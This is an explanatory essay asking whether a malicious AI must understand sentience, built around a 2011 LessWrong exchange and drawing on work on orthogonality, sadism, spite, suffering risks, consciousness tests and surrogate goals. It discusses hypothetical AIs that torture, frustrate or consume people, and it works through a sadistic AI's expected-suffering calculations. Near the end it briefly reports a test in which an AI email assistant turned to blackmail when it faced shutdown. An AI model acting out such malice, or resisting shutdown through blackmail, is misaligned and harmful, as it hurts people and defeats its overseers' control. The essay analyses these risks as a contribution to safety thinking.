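# Does a malicious AI need to understand sentience? The difficulty of friendly and malicious AI compared

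## The original exchange and the terms it needs

In discussions of AI risk, a friendly AI is a system whose goals lead it to protect and promote what people value, and a malicious AI is one that wants to harm others as an end in itself. Both definitions involve beings for whom things can go well or badly, so a designer of either system might first have to work out what sentience is, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In October 2011, users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI, discussed whether designers would need to do this and which system would be harder to make.

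The exchange began as an aside in the comments on *How Much Rent* (2011), an anonymous post about how much practical use people can get out of true beliefs. One of the post's illustrations was a character from a fantasy series who is in effect a confined, malicious superintelligence that can predict everything. A commenter called billswift remarked that malicious superintelligences are even less likely than "automatically Friendly" ones, meaning systems that turn out friendly though nobody programmed them to be. Billswift thought that the benefits of trade give a rational agent some reason to be friendly, and that it has no comparable reason to be malicious. Another commenter, jhuffman, doubted the argument about trade because people would have almost nothing to offer a superintelligence, just as an ant hill has almost nothing to offer someone who wants a lawn.

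A user named Incorrect disagreed with billswift, arguing that friendly and explicitly malicious AIs both need to understand what sentience is. Incorrect wrote that the malicious AI also needs some means of torturing sentient beings, while the friendly one also needs to know how to identify and preserve existing sentient beings and needs to know all human values, which Incorrect called "highly nontrivial". Readers voted the comment down to −4, and Incorrect later marked it as no longer endorsed, giving no reason in the thread. Nornagest replied that the comment would make a good argument that malicious AI is technically simpler than friendly AI. But Nornagest added that technical complexity is not the only constraint on which kinds of AI arise, and that a development team is extremely unlikely to choose to instil general malice.

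Set out as premises and conclusions, each with the section that tests it, the exchange comes to this:

1. A friendly AI must understand what sentience is. (*What trained models represent of suffering and malice*)
2. A malicious AI must understand what sentience is. (*The case that a malicious AI must understand sentience*; *The case that malice needs no account of sentience*)
3. Beyond this, a malicious AI needs only a means of torture. (*The case that a fully malicious AI is as hard as a friendly one*)
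4. Beyond this, a friendly AI needs to identify and preserve existing sentient beings and to know all human values. (*The case that a malicious AI is simpler to specify*)
5. So a malicious AI is technically simpler than a friendly one. (*How much training makes a model malicious or benevolent*)
6. Technical simplicity is not all that decides which kinds of AI arise. (*What the arguments and evidence support*)
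7. Almost no development team would choose to make a malicious AI. (*Who would build a malicious AI on purpose*)
8. Malice seldom arises by accident. (*How malice could arise without anyone intending it*)
9. So a malicious AI is very unlikely, simple or not.

Two of these steps are reconstructions. Incorrect did not write "only" in the third premise, but the fifth step does not follow without it. Nobody in the thread stated the eighth premise, and one commenter, dlthomas, in effect denied it by pointing out that military systems could have bugs. Nornagest's conclusion still needs it, because developers' good intentions rule out only the malice that developers would have to intend.

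The step from 1–4 to 5 is also weaker than it looks. A malicious AI needs a means of torture, which a friendly AI does not, so it isn't just a friendly AI with some requirements removed. The conclusion therefore depends on learning how to hurt people being easier than learning everything they value, which is plausible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length study of how to design a friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) roughly summarized friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and warned that the summary would make sense to fellow humans but not to an AI in its infancy. Only the first item, involuntary pain, is directly about how experiences feel.

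### Malice and indifference

Commenters in the thread disagreed about the word "malicious". Eugine_Nier thought billswift was using it in a non-standard way. In reply, wedrifid defined it as "Desire to do harm to another", as distinct from callous indifference. Eugine_Nier objected that this definition was so narrow that it hardly fit people either, since people want to harm others only when they believe they are punishing them. But wedrifid thought this was simply false, because people are sometimes malicious. As for AIs, wedrifid granted that one might have its own reasons to punish, but argued that it would hardly need to punish people it could consume as resources.

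Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. In *Epistemic Malevolence*, Baehr (2010) discusses Robert Adams's definition of malice as opposition to the good for its own sake, not merely as a means to something else. Baehr finds this too narrow. A soldier may come to hate enemies he would have nothing against in peacetime, and though his hatred serves his country, it may still be malevolent. Adams's narrower definition is more useful for comparing AI designs. If an AI harms people only as a means, any difficulty in giving it a goal lies in specifying the end, and no one has to specify the harm.

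Baehr adds a condition that would make malice more demanding. Someone raised to believe, on good testimony, that a good thing is evil may fight it all their life without being malevolent. Baehr concludes that opposition is malevolent only when people oppose what they themselves regard as good. An AI built to produce as much suffering as possible, with no view about whether suffering is bad, would then be malicious by wedrifid's definition but probably not by Baehr's. This report uses wedrifid's definition because such a machine would be just as terrible under either one, and the thread's question plainly covers it.

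The standard example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible exist. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, when this system takes a person apart for raw material, it does so because it has computed that this leads to more paperclips. It has not judged the person's life to be worth little, because it does not compute the worth of lives at all.

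Yudkowsky's study includes an example of malice called the "hell polis". He took the word "polis" from science fiction in which it means a self-contained society running on computers. In the hell polis, a ruling class behind impregnable defences creates countless trillions of sentient victims and tortures them. A need for resources explains the paperclip case, but it cannot explain this one. The victims were never in anyone's way, because they would not have existed if somebody had not wanted them to suffer.

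Most people who worry about AI worry about the paperclip kind of case. AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* treats indifference as a greater concern than malevolence and compares the likely human fate to that of insects, which people kill in great numbers without strong feelings about them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the most likely outcome of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the system consumes the Earth for resources while pursuing some other goal. Incorrect's comparison leaves out this kind of AI, which may be the simplest to specify because its goal need not mention sentient beings.

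### Four senses of "understand sentience"

Premises 1 and 2 turn on a verb with several meanings, some much more demanding than others.

Having the concept of sentience is the least demanding requirement. A system has the concept if it can use the word as people do, draw the usual inferences from it (such as that it is cruel to burn something that can suffer, but not to burn a log), and predict what people will say about a new case.

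Telling which things are sentient takes more than knowing how to use the word, since competent speakers disagree about crabs and insects. Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* gives a reason why a friendly AI would need at least part of this skill. An AI that models the world may form models of people that are themselves people, and so create people, and presumably end them, just by making predictions. The proposed safeguard is a one-sided test, which LessWrong's entry on the idea defines as returning 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that no person is there, while a result of 1 is inconclusive. A test that always returned 1 would meet the definition but be useless, and Yudkowsky had only trivial tests to offer.

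A malicious AI would need a different kind of accuracy from a friendly AI, which must not overlook any sentient beings. The malicious AI could overlook most of them and still do what it wanted, as long as the ones it tortured were sentient, which is safe to assume of humans. Incorrect listed "identify" only for the friendly AI, but torture also requires some identification, though apparently much less.

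A correct theory of why some things are sentient is much harder to get. It would explain what gives rise to feeling in a brain or a program, and no existing theory is generally accepted. A designer might manage without one by using the one-sided test. If every person meets some known condition, a system that fails the condition is not a person, even if nobody knows what else being a person requires.

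People also use "understand" to mean sharing the sufferer's feelings. How much this adds to the other senses is partly an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in people with psychopathy, a condition marked by weak empathy. *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues in which subjects sorted misdeeds into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, knowing that exactly half belonged in each group. Subjects with higher total psychopathy scores did not sort worse, but those with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, a clever subject can learn the patterns in how other people use moral words, and rely on feeling only where those patterns don't settle the answer. A language model can also learn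 such patterns.

It is also not obvious that a machine needs experiences of its own to deal with beings that have them. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that human-style self-aware consciousness is just one way for a mind to model itself, and that a machine without it could still predict and steer the world. If that is right, a system could have the concept of sentience, and even reliably tell sentient things from others, without feeling sympathy or empathy for anyone.

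Incorrect's phrase "what sentience is" suggests a theory of sentience. Torturing people doesn't require one, as human torturers have long shown. Premise 2 is much easier to accept if it requires only the concept of sentience, but a capable system may well acquire that concept whatever its goals are.

### Knowing a value and being moved by it

Incorrect lists things the friendly AI would need to know, but knowledge alone would not make the system friendly. A torturer who knows exactly what a prisoner values can use that knowledge to torture him more effectively. What an AI knows may be separate from what it tries to bring about.

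Arbital uses the paperclip maximiser to separate knowing what is good from being motivated by it. The machine could predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about goodness and still go on making paperclips, because its choices depend only on how many paperclips result. Arbital uses the label "universalist moral internalism" for the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate every being that has it. Anyone who holds this view has to deny either that such a machine is possible or that it truly understands goodness. The second reply is easy to make but achieves little, since the machine predicts and acts exactly as before.

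*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay critical of Arbital's general position, accepts that a system can map human morality perfectly without adopting it, but disputes that intelligence will serve any goal whatever. It argues that systems that arise, compete and improve themselves will tend towards valuing intelligence itself, and that a petty fixed goal such as making paperclips will be a handicap. Sustained malice towards humans might be a similar handicap, though the essay does not discuss this, and its author does not promise that such systems will be kind.

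The evidence from people is less clear-cut than the thought experiment. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, raises the possibility that people with psychopathic traits can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. Earlier studies had linked psychopathy to utilitarian choices of action, such as harming one person to save several, but not to the corresponding judgments about what is right. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more direct test, in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and asked others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's understanding of society's rules, it should have been related to the answers in the same way for both questions. The results suggested that both a different understanding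 of the rules and different personal standards play a part. So in people, not caring and not quite knowing seem to occur together to some extent, though this does not show that they must in a machine with a different history.

### Goals, and two kinds of difficulty

The usual formal way to separate an agent's knowledge from its goals is a utility function, a rule *U* that gives every outcome a number. The agent predicts the outcomes of each available policy and picks the policy with the highest expected *U*, so its knowledge goes into the predictions and its goals are in *U*. For the paperclip maximiser, *U* counts paperclips. For a sadistic AI, one with an intrinsic preference for more suffering, *U* would rise with the amount of suffering, and for a spiteful one it would rise as others failed to get what they want. A friendly AI's *U* would have to reflect whatever people value, in the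 right proportions.

This is an idealisation. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is right to object that real neural networks are messy physical systems, with no compartment that protects a goal from being changed by learning. But the idealisation lets us say what "technically simpler" means by separating the difficulty of building a capable system from the difficulty of specifying its goal. An AI that could torture people on a large scale and an AI that could protect them on the same scale would both have to be very capable, so the first difficulty differs little between them, and premise 5 has to be about the second.

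Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis gives a reason to treat the two difficulties as independent. It holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. But if people could work out how to achieve an outcome when paid enough, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake could work it out at least as well. By this test, torture is an entirely tractable goal, and so is kindness, at least to the extent that people could work out how to be kind if they were paid to.

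The thesis concerns which agents are possible, but developers also have to get the chosen goal into a real system. Arbital's article says some goals may be much harder to build in than others. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, thought that if the thesis failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. That would support premise 5, though for a reason unrelated to sentience.

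Yudkowsky was optimistic early on about how much of the work friendliness would take. More computing power would make AI easier to build without obviously making it easier to make friendly. Even so, he expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on everything else, so a rival who skipped it would gain no great advantage. He made an exception for the case where developers had enough computing power to evolve an AI instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and might take up most of the programmers' effort. Developers now train large neural networks on data instead of writing their inner workings by hand, which is arguably closer to evolving an AI than to designing one.

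## The case that a malicious AI must understand sentience

Incorrect gave no argument for the second premise, that a malicious AI must understand what sentience is. The best argument for it is that an agent that wants to cause suffering but can't tell what is able to suffer will waste much of its effort on things that feel nothing. Many things can't suffer, and some things appear to suffer when they don't, such as dolls, actors playing a death scene and perhaps programs that complain.

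The argument applies most directly to sadism, an intrinsic preference for more suffering. The preference can be unconditional or depend on a belief about the victim, usually that the victim deserves to suffer. Someone who wants a criminal to suffer for what he did, or an enemy for the side he is on, is a sadist in this sense. So are many of the punishers Eugine_Nier had in mind in the LessWrong thread, if they want the suffering itself and not, say, deterrence. A sadist need not enjoy anything. People can want a murderer to suffer, and think it fair when he does, without taking pleasure in it. A machine with no feelings could therefore be a sadist. Spite, the wish to frustrate what others want, is a separate motive, and the argument from waste does not apply to it as easily.

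### A sadist with the wrong theory

Suppose an AI's utility function is the total amount of suffering, and it has 1,000 units of resources. It can use one unit to build a puppet, a machine that screams, flinches and begs convincingly but feels nothing. Tormenting a real person takes ten units, because people need food and guarding. Each tormented person would produce one unit of suffering, as would each puppet if it could feel.

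Suppose a malicious AI wrongly believes that anything that behaves as if it is in pain is in pain. It builds 1,000 puppets that behave this way and counts 1,000 units of suffering, but it has produced none. It could have used the same resources to torture a hundred people instead.

The AI could make this mistake without being sure of its theory. If it gives a probability *p* to the puppets' feeling pain, it expects 1,000*p* units of suffering from puppets and 100 from people, so it builds puppets whenever *p* is above 0.1. Even an AI that was 80 per cent sure its puppets felt nothing would build them, because they would produce ten times as much suffering as people if they did feel pain. But it would also have a good reason to investigate first. If it acted at once, it would expect 200 units of suffering. If it could learn the truth beforehand, it would expect 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280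 units. Knowing what can suffer would therefore increase the suffering it expects to cause by up to 80 units, or 40 per cent.

Experience would not correct the error. A paperclip maximiser with a faulty machine can count its paperclips and notice the shortfall, but a sadistic AI can't count pains. It observes screams, which puppets that feel nothing can also produce, so practice would only make it better at getting puppets to scream. This is probably the best reason to think that a sadistic AI needs to know something about sentience and can't rely on trial and error.

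However, the deluded AI is still malicious, because it wants suffering and works hard to produce it. The example therefore supports premise 2 much more strongly as a claim about what an AI needs to succeed at malice than as a claim about what it needs to have the motive.

A retributive sadist would have no interest in puppets, since a puppet has done nothing to deserve punishment. It targets particular people, and it can safely assume that they feel. It has to work out who did what and whether they were responsible, so it needs a concept of what people deserve as well as a concept of suffering. A sadist who hates a whole group only has to know who belongs to it.

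### Wanting suffering and wanting screams

The AI with the puppets may also have wanted screams all along and made no mistake. One way to find out would be to tell it that the puppets feel nothing. *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2024), a study of Arthur Schopenhauer's views on malice, describes a similar test. Two people take part in a version of the Milgram experiment, in which participants follow orders to give what they believe are increasingly painful electric shocks to a "learner" in another room. One is an egoist who obeys because he does not care about the learner's pain, while the other is malicious and obeys because he enjoys it. If they find out that the learner was an actor who felt nothing, the malicious participant will presumably be very disappointed, and the egoist will not.

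An AI that wanted suffering would abandon its puppets, like the malicious participant. If it carried on as before, it would have wanted only the screams. A sadistic AI must therefore represent suffering as distinct from its usual signs, so that learning more about the signs can change what it does. That roughly amounts to having the concept of sentience, which is the least demanding of the four senses of "understand". The argument for premise 2 seems sound in this sense.

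Schopenhauer's account explains why the two participants differ. He traced human conduct to three basic incentives: compassion, which aims at another's wellbeing; egoism, which aims at one's own; and malice, which aims at another's misfortune. An egoist may ruin someone's life for a trivial gain, but the harm is only a means. Schopenhauer gave malice the maxim "Harm everyone to the extent that you can", and thought people follow it even against their own interests.

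Hassan argues that getting pleasure from malice doesn't make someone an egoist. Philosophers since Joseph Butler have used the same argument against the claim that all kindness is selfish. Helping someone pleases only a person who already cares how the other is doing, and likewise hurting someone pleases only a person who already wants the other to suffer. Malicious and compassionate people both take an interest in what another person feels, whereas an egoist treats people as tools or obstacles. Hassan concludes that malice requires some cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else is going through.

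Julian Young, another reader of Schopenhauer, disputes the distinction. Schopenhauer also wrote that malicious people are in torment and seek relief in the sight of others' suffering, and Young concludes that malice is a disguised form of egoism. If he is right, puppets might satisfy a malicious person who didn't know they were puppets, because a convincing imitation of suffering would bring the same relief. Hassan replies that cruelty can begin as a way of soothing oneself and become an end in itself, with relief as a by-product. The dispute matters less for an AI whose designers made suffering its goal, because such an AI has no torment of its own to relieve.

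Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, held that cruelty involves sensing the victim's pain. In his book on sympathy he distinguished *Nachfühlen*, sensing what another person feels, from *Mitgefühl*, feeling sorrow or joy on their account. He considered *Nachfühlen* a form of knowledge with no moral worth of its own. A novelist needs a great deal of it but need not sympathise with any of the characters, and a person can coherently say that they feel what someone is going through but have no pity for them. Cruel people have this knowledge too, and their enjoyment grows as they sense the victim's pain increasing.

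Cruelty is therefore quite unlike insensitivity, which Scheler saw in melancholic patients too absorbed in their own feelings to take in anyone else's. It also differs from brutality, in which people sense what others feel but disregard it. Someone who mistook a man for a block of wood could not even be brutal to him. Scheler thought that people can be brutal to a tree but not cruel to it, because brutality requires only a sense that the thing is alive.

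By these definitions, an indifferent AI that predicts people's pain accurately but gives it no weight is more like a brutal person than an insensitive one. The AI with the puppets is trying to be cruel to blocks of wood. Scheler's account fits premise 2 very well, but he was describing human cruelty, and a definition drawn from people cannot show that a machine would need the same abilities to do the same harm. Scheler was not alone in linking empathy with cruelty. When two anthropological writers presented empathy's "dark side" as a new idea, Throop and Zahavi replied that leading theorists of empathy already knew at the beginning of the twentieth century that it could be put to bad uses.

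### What a friendly AI could get wrong

A friendly AI could also waste its efforts on puppets. A comment on *Not understanding sentience is a significant x-risk*, a post by the company AE Studio, described agents that maximise the welfare of AI systems which people wrongly believe to be sentient. The agents might neglect humans and animals if these systems seemed easier to please or copy than humans. The commenter compared this to a paperclip maximiser, with the added danger that very moral people might help it along. Someone who replied doubted that the welfare of AIs would compete with that of people in this way. But if resources are limited and puppets take few of them to make, a friendly AI could spend its resources on puppets instead of sentient beings, just as a sadistic AI could.

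Missing a real sufferer is a more serious error for a friendly AI, which may torture or kill the being it has overlooked. *Nonperson Predicates* describes how an AI could create people merely by trying to predict them accurately. Astronomers modelled the planets' movements moment by moment, which made their predictions accurate enough to deduce Neptune from disturbances in the path of Uranus. Highly detailed models may likewise be an AI's best way to predict people, including what they say about subjective experience. The AI might try millions or even trillions of these models and delete each one that turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether the abstractions in such models would prevent them from being conscious, because the abstract parts would still belong to an interacting system that might be sentient.

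An AI could use several of the one-sided tests Yudkowsky proposed as a safeguard, and a model would be safe to run if any of them returned 0. A quick test might clear nearly all the models the AI needed, leaving the harder tests for models of actual people. Yudkowsky thought that half an understanding of consciousness would in theory be enough to build such tests, but he suspected that in practice nobody can resolve only half of their confusion about it.

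One commenter asked why the designers couldn't leave this problem to the AI. The answer was that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another commenter could not see how an AI could be friendly without telling people from non-people. Someone suggested in reply that designers could point to the people whose wishes the AI should serve, since few cases are doubtful at present apart from chimpanzees, cryonics patients and the like. But pointing to existing people would not show the AI which of its own models would be people.

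Pointing would work much better for a sadistic AI, because it could miss most sufferers and still succeed. Any human who is awake and responsive would do as a victim.

Activities other than prediction could also create new sufferers. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider an AI that builds worker robots or software agents to carry out its plans. Evolution produced pain as a way of guiding behaviour, so pain may be the simplest way to do it, and an AI might give its workers the capacity for pain because it was efficient. The workers might not feel much pleasure. According to a psychological theory they cite, negative emotions trigger specific responses to specific problems, while positive ones encourage individuals to build up skills, friendships and other resources. An AI that wanted to stay in control might have little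 use for workers with resources of their own. An AI might also simulate humans to study their psychology, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals.

Only some of these harms would come from misunderstanding sentience. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that gives suffering no weight, and a utilitarian AI that knowingly builds suffering workers because designing better ones would delay settling space. By one estimate they cite, each second of delay loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A better theory of sentience would not change what either AI did. It could help with what they call anthropocentrism, in which an AI cares only about humans, or about minds that resemble humans by some criterion. Such an AI could be friendly to everyone its designers had thought of and still create a great deal of suffering in its computers. An AI that takes no care to avoid this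 will create a great many sufferers by chance if very simple algorithms can suffer, and fewer if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model.

### Tests for consciousness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers do not yet have a test that would settle such questions. The most developed approach appears in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), whose authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher David Chalmers. It derives features that a conscious system should have from each of several scientific theories of consciousness, then checks AI systems for those features. The result is a credence, or degree of confidence, that a particular system is conscious.

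The approach depends on the disputed assumption, held by computational functionalists, that computations of the right kind are sufficient for consciousness. If that is true, engineers can check whether a program performs them. One candidate is a gating mechanism, which selects some information and distributes it for further processing. Ordinary computers can apparently implement it. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living substrate, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains. If they are right, a program could have every computational indicator of consciousness and, like the puppets, feel nothing.

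The other theories also disagree about existing machines. According to *AI and Consciousness*, an overview of the debate, integrated information theory may imply that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent.

Asking the systems themselves does not help much. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay about the 2025 work, mentions an experiment in which researchers applied a kind of lie detector to the internal workings of language models. Models that claimed to be conscious registered as truthful, and models that denied it registered as lying. But the essay notes that this result may still come from copying human text, since people who write about themselves generally assume they are conscious. Mimicry is still a concern in research on indicators, and is one of the subjects of *Consciousness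 indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026).

It is also hard to see how anyone could check a proposed test for sentience, which limits a malicious AI as much as a friendly one. A commenter on the AE Studio post pointed out that there are no "ground truth labels" for consciousness, except perhaps for humans and inanimate objects. A test that gets both right may still be wrong about everything in between, including most animals and any software that might be conscious.

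A sadist would need more than a reliable test for consciousness, because a conscious being might have experiences without any that feel bad. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would pursue greater pleasure without ever suffering. Such a mind could pass every test for consciousness and still be useless to a sadist.

### Whether malice needs a theory or fellow feeling

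None of this shows that a sadist needs a correct theory of sentience. The AI with the puppets can act on a probability, which is all the indicators are meant to provide, and it can always torture people instead. Scheler's account suggests that the AI may not even need explicit probabilities. He denied that people infer one another's feelings from behaviour, and thought that we perceive shame directly in a blush and joy in a laugh. Dillard-Wright (2007), in *Sympathy and the Non-human*, illustrates the view with babies, who recognise their mothers' pleasure or anger without inferring it, and takes this to mean that people can sympathise with animals without fully understanding animal minds. If so, people can presumably be cruel to animals without fully understanding them either.

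But direct perception is reliable only where expression and feeling normally occur together, as they do in humans and familiar animals. Scheler thought that it weakens as animals become less like us, and a good puppet is designed to make us see feelings it doesn't have.

A sadistic AI that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would have a use for a theory of sentience. Programs, like the victims in Yudkowsky's hell polis, might take far fewer resources to keep than people, but to create trillions that suffer, the AI would need a good idea of what makes a program suffer. Its designers would not have to supply the answer, because a capable sadist would have every reason to look for it. It could also do this research more freely than a friendly AI, which has to avoid creating sufferers while it learns what they are. A correct theory would therefore affect how much suffering a malicious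 AI could cause, but the AI could be malicious, and very dangerous to humans, before it had one.

The argument gives even less support to the idea that a malicious AI must share its victims' feelings. Scheler pointed out that someone can understand a drowning man's terror without feeling a weaker version of it. Compassion would hinder a sadist. The cruel people Scheler described do sense the quality of their victims' pain, which is more than predicting it, but a machine probably wouldn't need to do even that. It could choose the more painful of two treatments based on what earlier victims said, how they behaved and how their bodies reacted.

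## The case that malice needs no account of sentience

A sadistic AI needs a concept of suffering because suffering is what it wants, but a malicious AI could have other aims. It might only want to stop people getting what they want, which would require a model of their wishes but not of their feelings. Deliberate harm can also come from an agent that makes threats, or from one that seeks screams and injuries whether or not anyone feels anything. These are possible counterexamples to premise 2, the claim that a malicious AI must understand what sentience is.

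### Spite

Spite is the most direct counterexample. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. It may be spiteful towards everyone, a particular group, or only those who seem to have wronged it or broken a norm. They consider general spite rare in humans, but the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers ubiquitous.

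Suppose *u*(*x*) measures how well an outcome *x* satisfies a victim's preferences. A spiteful AI tries to maximize −*u*(*x*), and nothing in that formula refers to feeling. Chess programs similarly score a position for the opponent as the negative of their own score and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. They aren't spiteful, since their only goal is to win the game, but they work against a person's aims very effectively without any concept of disappointment.

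In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler (2025) suggests that spite is to sadism as preference utilitarianism is to hedonistic utilitarianism. Hedonistic utilitarians want more happiness and less suffering, while preference utilitarians want everyone to get what they want, whatever that is. Similarly, a sadist cares about what the victim experiences, but a spiteful agent cares whether the victim's preference is violated, even if the victim feels no worse for it.

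Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism usually agree in practice, because people mostly prefer what they expect to make them happy. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guesses that his own selfish preferences match his hedonic desires about 90 per cent of the time. One exception he gives is a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling. A spiteful AI could break the fast by putting sugar in the monk's water without his ever knowing, but a sadistic AI would gain nothing by this and might prefer him hungry. Tomasik also imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, although it gets no pleasure from this and is in agony throughout. A sadist would torture the pig, but a spiteful agent would keep it comfortable in order to frustrate its desire.

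Buhler lists some signs that a sadist is not also spiteful. Such a sadist doesn't lose interest when the victim consents, inflicts physical pain more than psychological pain, wants to witness the suffering or otherwise be certain of it, and ignores things it believes have preferences but no sentience. A purely spiteful AI would differ especially on the last point. If it learned that the screaming puppets in the earlier example felt nothing, it would still need to know whether they wanted anything.

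In people, spite and sadism are seldom so distinct. Buhler's *Understanding Sadism* (2025) gives the example of someone who eats more meat just to enjoy how much this upsets a vegetarian. Buhler thinks most spiteful-looking acts are of this kind, and that people rarely violate a preference just to violate it, without caring about the reaction. If so, human spite usually involves a concept of suffering. But people know from experience how it feels not to get their way, and they can hardly help imagining that feeling in others. An AI whose goal was −*u*(*x*) would have no reason to care about anyone's reaction, except as evidence that it had succeeded.

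### Wanting without feeling

A more serious objection is that attributing preferences to something means treating it as a mind, so an AI that understands preferences already understands a good deal about sentience. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 °C prefers the room at that temperature, and whether someone who opens a window violates its preference. He thinks that when people talk about preferences they mean the desires of an agent, especially a conscious one. He might give the thermostat's preference an extremely small weight, but he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. A spiteful AI with no view on the matter could fill a warehouse with thermostats, open the windows, and count millions of victims without having harmed anyone.

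A spiteful AI therefore needs some account of what a preference is, but the account may not have to mention feeling. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) describes an influential view on which a desire is a state that combines with an agent's beliefs to produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the agent desires. This definition does not mention consciousness, and some philosophers hold that corporations have desires of their own in this sense. There is also evidence that ordinary people mean it literally when they say that a company wants something. Yet, as Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." A spiteful AI could try to ruin Samsung's plans without supposing that the company feels anything.

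However, a malicious AI that inferred people's desires only from their behaviour would often get them wrong. Mogensen distinguishes behavioural desire, which is being motivated to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect pleasing or looking forward to it. George H. W. Bush said of his agreement to some of the Democratic leadership's demands, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". He had a behavioural desire to compromise but no attitudinal one. An AI that watched only his actions would conclude that he wanted the deal. If the AI had then wrecked the deal, he might have been relieved.

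The pseudonymous writer niplav points out a related problem with inferring preferences from choices. An observer that doesn't assume people are somewhat irrational can always conclude that they are fulfilling their preferences perfectly at every moment. A spiteful AI that reasoned like this would think it had failed to frustrate people's preferences, no matter what it did to them.

To be good at spite, then, an AI must know what people like as well as what they do, and liking is much more closely related to sentience than behaviour is. Lin, whom Mogensen discusses, thinks that attitudinal desire partly consists in feeling a certain way about the thing desired, so only a conscious being can have it. Mogensen agrees that it involves a positive emotion or something similar, or at least a disposition to have one, but argues that such states could occur without consciousness. Even if Lin is right,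 it follows only that the victims of this kind of spite are conscious, not that the AI must know this. The AI could learn what people hope for and dread from what they say and write, without having any view about whether they experience anything.

### What an extortionist has to know

*Credible Commitments*, a text on strategy, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes. The costs do not have to be painful. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She does this so that Bob, an extortionist who would otherwise have threatened to kill her, may threaten to make the sphere instead. If he carries out that threat, she will still be alive.

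Suppose Bob demands £10 million. Alice would give up £50 million to prevent the sphere, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will make it if she refuses. Refusing has an expected cost of £15 million, so she pays. At 10 per cent, the expected cost would be £5 million, and she would refuse. Bob has to estimate how much Alice minds the sphere and how far she believes him, but his plan does not depend on whether she would feel anything on seeing it.

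Alice could also be a program. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of protection on language models using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the models to give in to the second threat exactly as often as to the first. Fine-tuning the model and having it first translate the threat to burn money into the ordinary threat both came much closer to this than a simple instruction did.

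In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to the pointless ones. The researchers suggest that the models had seen very few truly pointless threats in their training data, because someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person wants to prevent it. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, these threats worked without anyone having to decide whether a language model can suffer.

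Threats in war usually involve pain. Thomas Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that anyone who wants to exploit the power to hurt must know what an adversary treasures and what scares him. The adversary must also understand what he can do to avoid the violence. Schelling says that suffering requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose", and having something to lose is enough for a threat.

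But a threat made purely for gain is not malicious, because the threatener wants the money and sees the harm only as a means of getting it. Schelling thought that coercion is possible only when the threatener gets much less satisfaction from the victim's pain than from what the victim can do for him. Enemies who most enjoyed each other's pain would just hurt each other. Malice even makes extortion harder, since victims have no reason to pay unless paying will spare them, and a sadist can't easily promise that. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describes a test in which an AI assistant in charge of a company's email turned to blackmail when it faced shutdown. LawAI presents this as self-preservation, which requires no wish to hurt anybody.

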